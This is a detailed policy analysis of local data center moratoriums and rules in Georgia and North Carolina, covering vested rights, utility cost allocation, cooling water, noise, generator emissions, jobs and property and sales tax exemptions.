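Before a Georgia county amends its zoning code or rezones land, it must hold a public hearing and publish notice in a newspaper 15 to 45 days ahead. The law is less clear about when a moratorium also requires a hearing and notice. A brief halt on permits does not change the zoning code and can be an emergency measure. A year-long halt on all permits looks much more like a zoning change, because it prevents a use of land for a significant time.

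Savannah gave formal notice and held a hearing before adopting its 155-day moratorium, and it requires both for an extension. Cherokee County and Milton each began with a pause of only 30 days. A short first pause can stop a rush of applications while officials arrange an advertised hearing on a longer one.

Lowndes County announced its moratorium proposal on August 21, 2026, and adopted it four days later. Four days was too short for a new 15-day notice, so the county presumably thought a 60-day pause didn't need one. The permanent ordinance will need full notice because it changes the zoning rules.

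A defective notice like the one that undid Jones County's 2025 zoning amendments can leave a county's old rules in force. A developer who files a proper application before the county repeats the notice and vote may be able to keep the old rules for its project. A county that has just written its first data center rules can reduce this risk by keeping its moratorium in force until it is sure the notice was correct.

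North Carolina and Georgia also differ in what they let a county pause. In Georgia, Bulloch County's commissioners voted 5-0 to extend a halt on applications to rezone land for housing and moved toward an outright ban on data centers, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Commissioners extend both moratoriums step toward outright ban on data centers*. A North Carolina county could not pause housing development to write new residential rules.

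### When a developer's right vests

Georgia's rules on vested rights come mostly from court decisions. A landowner can generally build under the rules in force when it files a proper building permit application. An owner can also acquire a vested right by spending heavily in reliance on an issued permit, an approved development plan or, sometimes, officials' assurances. In *Barker v. County of Forsyth* (1981), the Georgia Supreme Court recognized that substantial spending could create a vested right if the owner relied on the existing zoning and on officials' assurances that a permit would follow.

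| How far the developer has gone | North Carolina | Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| Has asked about a site but filed nothing | No protection from a moratorium | No vested right |
| Owns land with suitable zoning but has not applied for a permit | No exemption from a moratorium, but the owner's consent is needed for a later downzoning | Usually no vested right, unless the owner spent heavily in reliance on an approved plan or officials' assurances |
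| Has filed a complete application | Can choose the old rules once processing resumes | The old rules usually apply to a building permit |
| Has a valid building permit | Exempt from a moratorium | Protected once the owner has spent substantially in reliance on it |

The land on Coleman Road in Lowndes County had the right zoning, but no one had applied for a permit. The 2025 rezoning does not, by itself, guarantee Pope Langdale that the rules will stay the same. He would have a stronger claim if he had spent a lot of money because officials assured him that a data center could go ahead. In March 2026 the county said it had not decided whether to allow data centers, so he would find it hard to argue that he relied on such assurances for anything he spent after that.

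The commissioners could therefore probably apply new limits on noise, height and cooling to the site. They could also stop allowing data centers in the light manufacturing district, though that would be more likely to lead to a lawsuit. Georgia landowners can challenge zoning that harms them significantly while doing little for public health, safety or welfare. Langdale would point out that the same board had approved the rezoning knowing that a data center was likely. In North Carolina, he could have blocked the change by refusing to sign.

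A company that had filed a proper building permit application in the gap after the Lowndes moratorium ended could have claimed that the old rules applied to it, even if the board adopted an ordinance in December.

Companies had only inquired about Canton's mill site, so none qualified for an exemption and the town could safely pause applications. But if the moratorium expires before the town has new rules, a company that applies in the gap could use permit choice to keep the old rules, even if the town adopts new ones a month later.

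A company that applied for a land disturbance permit in Cobb the day before the moratorium would have been in an uncertain position, because applying to clear land is not the same as applying for a building permit. It would have had a good argument that the county could not refuse the next permit if staff had issued the first one and the company had spent heavily on grading, but a much weaker argument if it had only applied.

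### What the states could change

In 2026, Georgia's legislature considered *House Bill 1012* (Romman, Ridley and colleagues, 2026), which would bar every county and city from issuing permits for data center construction until March 1, 2027. In it, the sponsors called data centers "a valuable economic resource" but argued that the state needed time to understand their effects. The state constitution gives zoning power to local governments, so the sponsors relied on a separate clause that lets the legislature restrict land use to protect natural resources and the environment.

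The bill had two practical problems. It exempted any permit issued before July 1, 2026, so developers would have had a few months to rush to get permits, and the pause would in effect have lasted only eight months. It also set no minimum size for a data center, so an ordinary company adding a small server building could have had to wait along with the developer of a 900 MW campus.

Georgia legislators ended the session without passing House Bill 1012 or the other main data center proposals, which left Cobb and other counties to write their own rules.

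Later in 2026, U.S. Senator Raphael Warnock called for a statewide moratorium while visiting Effingham County, near Savannah, where OpenAI plans a $20 billion data center that would draw 3,200 MW. His office's *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium* lists five conditions for exempting a project: no resulting increase in water or electric bills, no "sweetheart" tax deals, no nondisclosure agreements, no air or water pollution, and clear information about noise and light.

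The pollution condition would be very hard for any data center with diesel backup generators to meet, so a strict version of the plan would be close to a ban. Warnock has no vote in Georgia's legislature, which would have to pass any statewide moratorium.

In North Carolina, the campaign has focused on the governor. On October 28, Chatham County leaders and environmental activists asked Governor Josh Stein to enact a statewide moratorium (Taylor, 2026, *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). The speakers included the chair of the county board, which had already lost to ECO TIP in court. A statewide moratorium could spare counties from defending their own ordinances, but developers with vested rights would still have reason to sue.

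Organizers counted Chatham as the sixth county to request a statewide pause. Their list also includes Forsyth, where the board had rejected its own moratorium about four weeks earlier, so the count does not mean that six county boards voted for a statewide pause. Stein would probably need the legislature's help to impose one, because the existing statute gives the power to pause development to local governments.

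The legislature could also take local power away. Frank Lay raised that possibility in Clyde, though as of December 5 there was no sign that lawmakers had passed a law overriding local data center rules. His warning is worth taking seriously because the 2024 downzoning provision, part of a bill mostly about hurricane relief, reduced local control across the state.

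## How strong are the objections about electricity, water and noise?

The objection about electricity bills has the best support, at least for the years after Georgia's current rate freeze ends in 2028. The water objection is strong against some data centers and weak against others, depending on their cooling design. Noise can be a serious nuisance, but a county can limit it. There is very little evidence that data centers poison groundwater.

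### How much electricity 100 MW is

A data center runs day and night, so its yearly use adds up quickly. For a steady 100 MW:

1. A year has 8,760 hours, and 100 MW × 8,760 hours is 876,000 megawatt-hours, or 876 million kilowatt-hours (kWh).
2. State regulators' typical Georgia household uses 1,000 kWh a month, or 12,000 kWh a year.
3. Dividing 876 million by 12,000 gives 73,000 households.

The Atlanta Regional Commission's rule of thumb of 650 homes per megawatt gives a lower figure, 65,000 homes, because it is based on slightly more electricity per home. A data center that averaged 80 percent of its maximum would use about as much electricity as 58,000 households.

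OpenAI's planned campus in Effingham County would need 32 times as much power, 3,200 MW. That is about 15 percent of Georgia Power's existing capacity, which the *2025 Data Center Fact Sheet* lists as 22,000 MW (Georgia Public Service Commission, 2025). Georgia Power and OpenAI say the campus could cut its use by about a third when other customers' demand surges, according to *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center* (Kann, 2026). That flexibility is valuable because a utility has to build enough plants for its busiest hours.

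### How one big customer changes everyone else's bill

Many of a utility's costs, such as those for plants and lines, are fixed however much electricity it sells. Suppose a small utility has $1,000 in fixed costs and sells 100 units of electricity each year, so each unit has to bring in $10. A new data center then pays the utility $200 a year. If serving it adds $150 in costs, the extra $50 helps pay for the existing system, and the other customers' price falls to $9.50 a unit. If serving it adds $250, the other customers have to cover the $50 shortfall, and their price rises to $10.50.

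Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared US states from 2019 to 2024 and found that electricity prices tended to rise less where use grew faster. But many utilities had spare capacity in those years, and Georgia Power now has to build more. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, the legislature's audit commission concluded in December 2024 that data centers were paying their share at the time. But it projected that growth in demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion Energy household's bill by 2040.

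Georgia Power's recent rate increases are poor evidence against data centers, because they largely covered other costs, including fuel and the new reactors at Plant Vogtle. Six increases since late 2022 added $43 a month to the average residential bill, St. John reported in *Georgia’s lame-duck utility commission OKs massive, pricey gas buildout*. Base rates, which cover plants and lines, are frozen through 2028, and a separate deal in 2026 cut the average residential bill by about $4 a month, Kann reported. A better test of the objection will come when Georgia Power starts charging for the plants it is building now.

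### Georgia's rules for customers above 100 MW

In January 2025 the commission allowed Georgia Power to set special terms for new customers that use more than 100 MW. Its announcement, *PSC Approves Rule to Allow New Power Usage Terms for Data Centers* (2025), says Georgia Power can make these customers pay for the generation and transmission built to serve them. Contracts can last 15 years instead of five, and Georgia Power must submit each one to the commission for review.

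The main protection is a minimum bill. Each month the customer pays the normal rate or the minimum, whichever is higher. A customer that leaves early still owes the minimum for the rest of the contract, as the environmental group NRDC (2026) explained in a joint letter with the Sierra Club's Georgia chapter and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy.

NRDC's best criticism is that the contracts are too short for power plants and lines that often last 30 years or more. If a utility spreads the cost of a $900 million plant evenly over 30 years, it has recovered only half of it when a 15-year contract ends. If the data center then closes and no similar customer replaces it, someone else has to pay the other $450 million. The groups want contracts of at least 20 years, which would reduce the unrecovered amount but not eliminate it.

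The letter also criticizes how Georgia Power divides generation costs among customer classes, based on each class's share of demand at the busiest hour of each month. NRDC warned that this method could assign residential customers roughly half the cost of plants built for OpenAI. The warning concerns a future rate case, in which the commission could choose another method.

The rule also seems not to have covered many existing contracts. Georgia Power's *Q1 2026 Large Load Economic Development Report* (2026) lists 22 projects with signed contracts, 21 of them for 100 MW or more. Commission staff had reviewed only six contracts under the new process before OpenAI's contract. At least 15 of the large contracts therefore appear not to have gone through that review, probably because the companies signed them before the rule took effect.

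### The bet on new power plants

In December 2025 the Georgia Public Service Commission voted 5–0 to let Georgia Power add 9,885 MW of capacity, about 80 percent of it for data centers and other large customers. The new capacity is mostly gas plants and batteries. In *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power’s Major Generation Expansion*, the law firm Perkins Coie put the construction cost at $16.5 billion and the possible cost to customers at $50 billion to $60 billion over several decades.

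A month earlier, the commission's staff had called the full plan too risky. They recommended approving about 3,100 MW immediately and another 4,300 MW if more data centers signed contracts by March 2026. They expected the full plan to raise the average household's bill by about $20 a month, or more if gas prices rose or the data centers did not come.

The staff then settled with Georgia Power. The company agreed to cover any shortfall in data center revenue from 2029 to 2031, and to use the revenue to put $8.50 a month of "downward pressure" on a typical household's bill. This means the bill will be $8.50 lower than it would have been without the revenue, so it could still rise by $20.

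The commission's announcement of the vote, *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025), argues that the commission will have time to cancel plants if data centers do not sign up. Jennifer Whitfield of the Southern Environmental Law Center told St. John that Georgia Power could still recover what it had spent before a cancellation. Both can be right, so canceling late would save customers much less than canceling early.

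By spring 2026 the demand looked more solid. Large customers had committed to 12,400 MW. About 9,600 MW of that was under contract, and the rest came from customers who had only requested service. Projects accounting for 8,500 MW of the total had broken ground. Georgia Power's list of possible projects is a far less reliable guide to demand. It stood at 76,200 MW in March 2026, but projects totaling 14,300 MW had dropped off the large-load part of the list in one quarter of 2025, Utility Dive reported.

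The greatest risk to households is therefore probably that the data centers close or use less electricity in the 2040s, when customers are still paying for the power plants.

### What the OpenAI contract changed

Georgia Power submitted its OpenAI contract for review in July 2026 with the terms redacted. In August, Tom Bond, the commission's director of utilities, said his staff would object unless the company made changes. That would have been the first objection under the new rule.

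On August 26 the two sides announced a deal in a joint letter to the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026). If a data center ends its contract early, Georgia Power will not try to recover the resulting shortfall from customers below 100 MW. The company will also publish a summary of each new contract. It raised the promised downward pressure to $15 a month for 2029 through 2031, if enough large contracts win approval to cover the new plants.

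This is a real improvement, because for those three years the rate case will assume a minimum amount of data center revenue. If less comes in, the company bears the loss. But the promise on early exits has gaps:

- It covers only the original term of the contract, so it does nothing about the second half of a plant's life.
- It measures the shortfall against the costs Georgia Power forecast. If a plant runs over budget, the promise might not cover the difference.
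- Either side can ask to revise the deal if a change in the law harms it.

Georgia Power's chief executive, Kim Greene, defended the state's system in an opinion piece, *Data centers raise electric prices and lower reliability, but not in Georgia* (2026). She has a good case for base rates up to 2031, but it is too early to say whether it holds for the decades after that.

Democrats won a majority on the commission in November and will hold three of its five seats from January 2027, according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power’s regulator for the first time* (2026). Commissioner Peter Hubbard plans hearings on why bills are high. The new majority will probably decide the 2028 rate case, which matters more to households than any single contract.

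### The fuel charge

Households pay for power plant fuel through a separate charge that the rate freeze does not cover. Data centers and other large customers mostly pay for fuel through Real-Time Pricing, in which the price changes with the cost of producing electricity.

Two nonprofit groups, GIPL and Southface, told the commission that under this arrangement smaller customers pay the whole cost of some items, including reserved space on gas pipelines. If Georgia Power reserves more pipeline space for plants that serve data centers, households could pay for it.

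The groups are advocates, but commission staff had a similar concern. The staff estimated that the pricing system could raise average residential costs by up to 11 percent by 2028, according to States Newsroom's *Georgia utility regulators greenlight probe into data center costs* (2026). The commission opened an investigation in July and scheduled the first hearings for September. Hubbard wanted a broader investigation, but the Republican majority voted him down after Georgia Power objected that it would take much longer.

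The investigation was due to finish by the end of December 2026. The commission can move some of the costs to large customers, though Georgia Power could ask to recover the money in its next rate case. Until the commission decides, this is the most specific evidence that data centers could raise household bills before 2029.

### Senate Bill 34, Cobb EMC and Duke Energy

Senate Bill 34 would have put the protection into state law. Senator Chuck Hufstetler, a Republican from Rome, wrote it to stop Georgia Power from charging residential customers for any of the cost of serving data centers. A committee rewrote it in February 2026 with language that Georgia Power and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, preferred. Hufstetler tried to restore his version on the Senate floor, but the chamber abruptly adjourned before a vote, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. House Bill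 1063, which set requirements for data center power contracts, passed the House but not the Senate.

A law would have been harder to undo than a commission rule. It would also have been difficult to apply, because data centers and homes share most of the grid, and engineers can't always say which customer a new line is for. Someone, probably the same commission, would still have had to divide the costs.

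None of these Georgia Power rules would protect Cobb EMC's members, because the commission does not set the cooperative's rates. Cobb EMC's board has adopted its own policy, which requires a data center to make long-term commitments and give financial guarantees so that existing members do not subsidize it. The data center must also pay any costs that result if it is delayed or canceled. The cooperative will not evaluate a request until the project has all its local approvals, which a new data center in unincorporated Cobb County can't get while the county's moratorium lasts.

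The policy has the right aims, but it does not specify how long a commitment must be, how much money a developer must put up, or how large a load must be to count as "extraordinary". A developer could also avoid the cooperative, since Georgia law generally lets new customers with loads of 900 kilowatts or more choose their supplier.

Duke Energy makes a similar argument in North Carolina to Georgia Power's in Georgia. It says that minimum payments and termination charges in its contracts with large customers protect other customers. But Senate Bill 266, a 2025 state law, shifted some fuel costs from industrial to residential customers. The electrical equipment at the Canton mill site would make a data center there cheaper to connect, but Duke would still have to obtain the power, and the saving would shrink if the data center needed much more power than the mill did.

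### How much water cooling takes

A data center's power demand can be used to estimate how much water it needs for cooling. A data center drawing a steady 100 MW produces 8.64 million megajoules of heat a day. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so removing all the heat by evaporation would take about 3.6 million liters, or 950,000 gallons, a day.

The water that the operator flushes out brings the total to about 1.2 million gallons. Actual use is often lower because outside air can do some of the cooling in cool weather. On a hot summer day, when a town's other customers also need the most water, use may be close to that total.

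Reports from the Southeast roughly match this estimate. Eli Tan reported in The New York Times in July 2025 that a data center like Meta's in Newton County, east of Atlanta, typically uses around 500,000 gallons of water a day. The city utility in Memphis, Tennessee, expected xAI's first data center there to need about a million gallons a day. Google's data center in Douglas County cools its servers with recycled wastewater, which spares the drinking water supply, though the water still evaporates.

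The claim that data centers need "millions of gallons" is therefore true only of very large ones that rely on evaporation. The City of Savannah made that claim about large-scale data centers in general, but one at the city's 10 MW threshold would need only about 120,000 gallons.

Closed-loop cooling removes most of this demand, typically leaving no more than 50,000 gallons a day. However, it usually releases heat through large outdoor fans and chillers, which tend to use more electricity than evaporative cooling. How much more depends on the climate and on how warm the servers can run. If a 100 MW data center needed an extra 5 MW, that electricity would supply about 3,650 households. The extra demand would be greatest on hot afternoons, when the grid has the least spare capacity.

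WWALS correctly argues that data centers also use water indirectly, through the power plants that supply them. A modern gas plant with a cooling tower evaporates roughly 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, according to the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Supplying 100 MW for a day would take about 480,000 gallons, often from a different river. But the extra 5 MW for closed-loop cooling would account for only 24,000 of those gallons, far less than the loop saves at the data center.

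Residents would have trouble checking how much water a data center used, whatever its cooling design. A 2026 proposal in Georgia's legislature to make companies disclose their water and electricity use failed, according to Inside Climate News' *Bills to Protect Ratepayers From Data Centers Fail in Georgia Legislature*.

### Have data centers "poisoned groundwater"?

Someone at a Lowndes County meeting said that data centers had "poisoned groundwater". The best-known complaint in Georgia comes from Newton County, where a couple living near the Meta site told Tan that their well water ran low and filled with sediment after construction began. Meta commissioned a study that found that the data center was unlikely to have affected the groundwater supply. That study is not independent, but the couple's evidence is mostly the timing. Sediment from construction is not poison, but it can ruin a well,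 and any large building site can cause it.

A case in Morrow County, Oregon, comes closer. Rolling Stone reported in November 2025 that Amazon's data centers were worsening nitrate pollution in the area's wells. Farms had caused most of the pollution over decades. The data centers drew water that already contained nitrate, evaporated part of it, and sent back wastewater with a higher nitrate concentration. That wastewater then went onto fields. Amazon replied that the problem was older than its data centers and that they used only a small share of the water.

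Even if Rolling Stone was right, the data centers only concentrated a pollutant that was already in the water. The same thing could happen near Valdosta only if a data center used evaporative cooling with polluted water and someone spread the wastewater on land. Closed-loop cooling largely avoids this, but the loop can contain antifreeze or chemicals that prevent corrosion, and the operator has to dispose of them properly.

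The statement is far too strong. A spill of diesel or coolant over Lowndes County's limestone is a more reasonable concern. The county can reduce that risk with double-walled tanks, leak detection and a lined drainage basin.

### Noise, and the Cherokee County mine

The cryptocurrency mine in Cherokee County, in the far southwestern corner of North Carolina, has shaped the debate in the mountains more than any data center. MountainTrue quoted a neighbor who heard it "every day, all day, all night." According to the Town of Waynesville's research list, neighboring Clay County prohibited cryptocurrency mining after seeing what happened there, and Fletcher, a town south of Asheville, does not allow it either.

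The complaints are credible, but neither MountainTrue's letter nor Waynesville's list gives a decibel reading, so they don't show how loud the mine was at a given distance.

Cooling fans make most of the noise at both the mine and an AI data center. But mines often use small, fast fans that blow straight outdoors, while a data center has walls around its servers and can use larger, slower fans outside. A well-designed data center should therefore be quieter than a mine that uses the same amount of power.

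It may also be much bigger. Ten times as many identical fans add 10 decibels, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. A 100 MW data center would therefore be about 10 decibels louder than a 10 MW one of the same design, and a neighbor would have to live about three times as far away to hear it at the same level.

Closed-loop cooling can make noise worse because it saves water by moving a lot of air outdoors. A strict noise limit is therefore more important in a county that requires closed-loop cooling, as Lowndes County's draft would.

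Virginia's audit commission found that data center noise is generally not loud enough to damage hearing, but that it can affect people who live nearby because it is constant. A decibel limit may not prevent this. Cobb County's draft allows 55 decibels at night. In 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommended an outdoor average of no more than 55 decibels in residential areas, on a scale that adds 10 to every nighttime reading. A constant 55-decibel hum scores about 61 on that scale, so a data center could comply with Cobb's limit and still exceed the EPA's recommendation. The usual way of measuring decibels also gives little weight to low-pitched sounds, which travel through walls more easily.

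The noise objection is therefore valid for a site next to homes, such as Coleman Road, but it is not a good reason to keep a data center out of a large industrial area.

### Backup generators and air pollution

A 100 MW data center might have 40 diesel generators of 2.5 MW each, plus spares. How much they pollute depends on the engines and how long they run. Federal standards allow large emergency generators to emit up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons combined per kilowatt-hour. The limit for the cleanest large generators is 0.67 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour.

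If all 40 ran at full power for an hour, the first kind could emit up to 640 kilograms and the second about 67. The EPA limits testing and maintenance to 100 hours a year for each emergency engine. At that limit, the first kind could emit up to about 64 metric tons a year and the second about 7. Most operators test for far fewer hours and at lower power, so actual emissions are usually much smaller. Virginia's audit commission concluded that operators rarely use their generators and that existing rules prevent most of the harm.

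A long power cut is different, because the EPA does not limit the hours an engine can run in an emergency. Five days without grid power after a hurricane would mean 120 hours of running, more than the testing permitted in a full year. Neighbors would breathe the exhaust while many of them had no power for air conditioning or air filters.

MountainTrue's warning about sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles mainly concerned the fossil fuel plants that supply data centers. Those plants do emit these pollutants, but when a data center uses grid power, the emissions affect people near the plants, who may live in another county. If a company burned gas on site all year, as Canton's large gas lines might allow, the pollution would affect the data center's neighbors.

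### What a permit can limit

| Harm | What local rules can do | What still grows with size |
|---|---|---|
| Household electricity bills | Very little, since state regulators and utility contracts decide who pays | New plants and lines |
| Water used on site | Require closed-loop cooling or recycled water | Water used at power plants |
| Groundwater pollution | Require safe tanks, drainage and coolant disposal | The amount of diesel stored |
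| Noise | Set limits at the property line, with setbacks and barriers | About 3 decibels for each doubling |
| Generator exhaust | Require cleaner engines and restrict testing | The number of engines |

A local government can also limit a data center's size through floor area, lot size or a cap on megawatts. In Georgia, a megawatt cap would need careful wording so that it did not regulate the power supply. A limit on floor area is legally safer but controls power use less precisely, because newer AI equipment uses much more power in the same space.

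## How many jobs and how much tax revenue were at stake?

A large data center can bring a county a few dozen to a few hundred permanent jobs and up to tens of millions of dollars a year in local taxes. The tax revenue is the stronger reason to allow one, but a county can give nearly all of it back in tax breaks, as Rutherford County, North Carolina, has done.

### Permanent jobs

At the Canton hearing, Randall Barnes estimated that a 100 MW data center would employ only about 45 people and that a larger one would not employ proportionally more, Smoky Mountain News reported. Jared Black, the electrician, pointed instead to the full parking lot at the Facebook data center where he works in Forest City, Rutherford County.

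Both men could be right. Facebook promised at least 42 full-time workers and contractors when it chose Forest City in 2010. About a decade later, it had 275 staff and contractors in four buildings, or roughly 69 per building, according to Business North Carolina's *Facebook likes Forest City*. The magazine did not count employees and contractors separately.

Statewide figures are closer to Barnes's estimate. In *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, a University of Georgia study for the state auditor, Justice and Shepherd (2025) estimated that Georgia's data centers had 1,873 permanent full-time workers in 2025, or about 30 at each of the 63 operating data centers. They based this on each building's size, power and type, using data from companies' applications for a state tax exemption, and did not count workers directly. Virginia's legislative audit commission found about 50 permanent jobs per data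 center, many of them held by contractors.

Barnes was only partly right about size. Putting more powerful computers in the same building adds few jobs, but a company that adds buildings also adds staff, as Facebook did.

In Lowndes County, Pope Langdale promised up to 400 jobs at an average of $135,000 a year. The pay is believable, since Justice and Shepherd's figures work out to about $140,000 per worker, including benefits. The number of jobs is much less certain, because 400 would be more than a fifth of Georgia's permanent data center jobs in 2025. Apple has about 400 employees at its data center in Maiden, North Carolina, but it has invested $5 billion there. DC BLOX would need to create only 25 jobs in Lowndes to qualify for Georgia's sales-tax exemption.

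### Construction jobs and jobs per acre

Construction employs far more people. Virginia's audit commission found that a data center takes 12 to 18 months to build and can employ about 1,500 workers at the peak. Justice and Shepherd estimated that 15,809 people built data centers in Georgia in 2025, earning about $78,000 a year on average. They got the job figure by entering $3.3 billion of construction spending into IMPLAN, a computer model of how money moves through the economy.

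The same model gives a total of 28,350 jobs if it includes suppliers and the businesses where construction workers spend their pay. Advocates often quote totals like this, but most of the extra jobs are spread around the state, so a single county is unlikely to get them all.

Temporary construction jobs help some places more than others. An electrician in Cobb County can go from one metro Atlanta site to the next without moving. In Canton, many of the workers would probably come from elsewhere and leave when the building was finished.

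The old Canton mill provided many more jobs for its land than a data center would:

| Site and use | Jobs | Acres | Jobs per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canton mill before it closed | About 1,000 | 185 | 5.4 |
| Canton mill site with as many workers as Forest City | 275 | 185 | 1.5 |
| Canton mill site with Barnes's 100 MW data center | 45 | 185 | 0.2 |
| Coleman Road in Lowndes County, if Langdale is right | 400 | 719 | 0.6 |

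The comparison in the table is a little unfair to Barnes's data center, which would not need the whole mill site. On 30 acres, it would provide 1.5 jobs per acre, and other employers could use the rest of the site if enough electricity remained for them.

The mill is not coming back, so a data center is better compared with a new factory. American Zinc Products, a recycling plant in Rutherford County, employs as many as 375 people on property that the county assessed at $167 million in fiscal 2020. Facebook employed 275 on property assessed at $1.3 billion. A town that mainly wants jobs should therefore prefer a factory if it can get one, though a data center adds more to the tax base.

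### What Forest City's data center pays

A data center owner pays local property tax on land, buildings and equipment. The tax is the assessed value multiplied by the local rate. North Carolina counties assess property at its full market value, and Georgia counties at 40 percent of it.

Rutherford County's *Comprehensive Annual Financial Report* for fiscal 2020 gives most of the figures needed to work through a real example:

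1. **Investment.** Facebook had planned to spend $450 million. By about 2021, the county's economic development director put the total at $1 billion.
2. **Assessed value.** The county assessed the property at $1.317 billion, or 16.6 percent of its entire tax base.
3. **Tax.** The county rate was 59.7 cents per $100, which gives about $7.86 million. The county actually collected $7.82 million.
4. **Tax break.** Under its agreement with Facebook, the county paid back $7.27 million, or 93 percent.
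5. **Revenue kept.** That left the county with about $553,000.

Facebook owned about a sixth of the county's taxable property but supplied only about 1 percent of the property tax revenue the county kept. The agreement lasts until 2040 and returns to Facebook 85 percent of the tax on land and buildings and 95 percent of the tax on equipment.

The higher refund on equipment matters because equipment makes up most of a data center's value. The size of Rutherford's refund implies that equipment accounted for about 79 percent of Facebook's tax bill. Companies usually replace servers every three to five years, so even without a refund, a county's revenue would depend on the owner continuing to buy new ones.

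Counties in metro Atlanta have kept much more. Justice and Shepherd combined the records of four large projects there into one typical complex, with $26 million of land, $452 million of buildings and $1.81 billion of equipment. The assessed value is 40 percent of the $2.28 billion total, or about $913 million. At the average combined local rate of 3.68 percent, the owner would owe $33.6 million a year. Local governments gave up 17.3 percent of that, leaving $27.8 million.

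If Rutherford County had given Facebook the same percentage discount, the county would have kept about $6.5 million in fiscal 2020, but Facebook might not have come on those terms. Textile mills and other factories had closed, and the county's unemployment rate reached 19.4 percent in January 2010, so its officials had little bargaining power.

Facebook also gave more than $1.1 million in grants to local schools and nonprofits in Rutherford County over about a decade, and it buys utility services from the town of Forest City. But the economic development director did not know of any supplier that had expanded in the county to be near the data center.

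A data center complex typical of those in Atlanta would bring Lowndes County roughly $4.5 million a year at its general tax rate, about a sixth of what that tax now raises. The county's schools would receive nearly $12 million. Both figures are before any tax break.

Susan Wehling, a Lowndes resident, told WTXL she wanted a rule that "the company must pay taxes". A zoning ordinance is the wrong place for that rule, because Georgia counties and their development authorities negotiate property tax breaks separately. Lowndes officials could most simply do what she wants by refusing DC BLOX a tax break.

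### The states' sales-tax exemptions

Both states also exempt data centers from sales tax on their equipment, which costs governments money whatever a county decides about property tax.

| | Georgia | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt purchases | Servers, related equipment and some building materials | Servers, power equipment and cooling equipment, and electricity until August 2026 |
| Minimum investment | $250 million in counties with more than 50,000 people, less in smaller ones | $75 million |
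| Minimum new jobs | 25 in counties with more than 50,000 people, 5 or 10 in smaller ones | None |
| Estimated yearly cost | $474 million in state tax in fiscal 2025 | $45 million to $57 million before the 2026 change |
| End date | 2033 | None for equipment |

The cost estimates are not directly comparable because North Carolina's leaves out the first set of equipment for new data centers, which includes the largest purchases.

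Whether Georgia's exemption is worth its cost depends partly on how many data centers would have come without it. Justice and Shepherd compared states over time, adjusting for electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers. They concluded that the exemption had caused 30 percent of the state's data center activity and that the rest would have happened anyway. Their estimate is uncertain because they had to estimate employment at many data centers from floor space. A 2022 study by the same university had assumed that the exemption caused 90 percent of the activity.

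In a summary published on Christmas Eve 2025, the state auditor's office credited the exemption with every data center job in the state. Three weeks later it cut the job and economic figures by more than two-thirds, Capitol Beat (2026) reported. The corrected *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts, 2025) credits the exemption with 8,505 construction-related jobs and 1,641 operations-related jobs.

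Georgia got back $41.5 million in other state taxes from that activity, or about 9 cents for each dollar it gave up. (The auditor's summary gives the return as 4 percent, which does not match its own figures.) Even if the exemption had attracted every data center in Georgia, the state would have recovered only about 29 cents for each dollar. The exemption therefore loses the state money under any plausible assumption about how many data centers it attracted.

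The tax exemption might still be good for the wider economy. Justice and Shepherd estimated that it added about $1.3 billion to Georgia's economy in 2025. If the state had collected the $474 million and spent it on schools, health care and other services, that spending would have added $625 million. But either option would have produced roughly 10,000 jobs. Most of the jobs from the exemption are tied to construction, so they will last only as long as companies keep building.

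A study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation found a much higher return, $2.10 in state and local taxes for each dollar given up, partly because it counted local taxes. Georgia's 9-cent figure excludes property tax, which is the largest public benefit of many data centers.

Counties can lose sales tax too, because Georgia's exemption covers local sales taxes, which average 3.49 percent, and counties cannot opt out. On $1.81 billion of equipment, the local tax would be about $63 million, more than the typical Atlanta complex pays in property tax in two years. A county loses this money only if the company would have come without the exemption.

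The total cost in Georgia is higher than the audit figure because a separate exemption covers large purchases of computer equipment. The governor's budget office estimated that the two programs together cost more than $1 billion in fiscal 2025 and expected that to nearly triple by 2027, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DATA SURGE* (2026).

### House Bill 1192 and Senate Bill 476

In 2024, Georgia's legislature passed House Bill 1192, which would have stopped the state from issuing new certificates for the exemption for two years while it studied how data centers affect the electrical grid. Governor Brian Kemp vetoed the bill, saying it would undermine investments in projects that companies were already developing, according to the Washington Examiner's *30% of Georgia’s data centers traced to 2018 tax break*.

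Kemp had a reasonable concern about developers who had planned around the exemption but did not yet have a certificate. The legislature could have addressed it by exempting projects already under way. The exemption also looked much cheaper when he made the decision. The 2022 study had projected that it would cost the state $44 million in 2024, according to ABC News' *Georgia lawmakers vowed to restrain tax breaks*. Justice and Shepherd later put the cost for that year at $451 million, about ten times as much.

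The Georgia Senate tried again on February 12, 2026, when it passed Senate Bill 476 by 32 votes to 18. The bill would have ended the data center exemption to help pay for a large income tax cut, with no state tax on the first $50,000 an individual earned, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Senate Votes to Slash Income Tax, End Data Center Breaks* (2026). In March the Senate also passed Senate Bill 410, which would have stopped new certificates but let companies keep existing ones.

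The House agreed to cut income taxes but left the data center exemption off its list of tax breaks to repeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Break Survives Georgia Income, Property Tax Push*. That ended the repeal effort for the year. "It would've been nice to get it done," said Senator Matt Brass, who had led it.

*Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 410* (Griffin and Dunn, 2026) estimated that the bill would raise $55 million to $78 million for the state in fiscal 2027 and $389 million to $556 million in fiscal 2030. The early estimate is lower because a separate exemption for computer equipment would have covered about 82 percent of the same purchases until the end of 2028, when it expires.

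### North Carolina ends its electricity exemption

North Carolina ended part of its sales tax exemption for data centers. Officials first had to estimate its cost, because companies did not have to report how much tax they saved. The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Sales & Use Tax Exemptions for Data Centers* (2026) used industry data to estimate the cost at $20 million a year for electricity and $25 million to $37 million for replacement equipment. In 2015, legislative staff had expected the whole exemption to cost $4 million a year.

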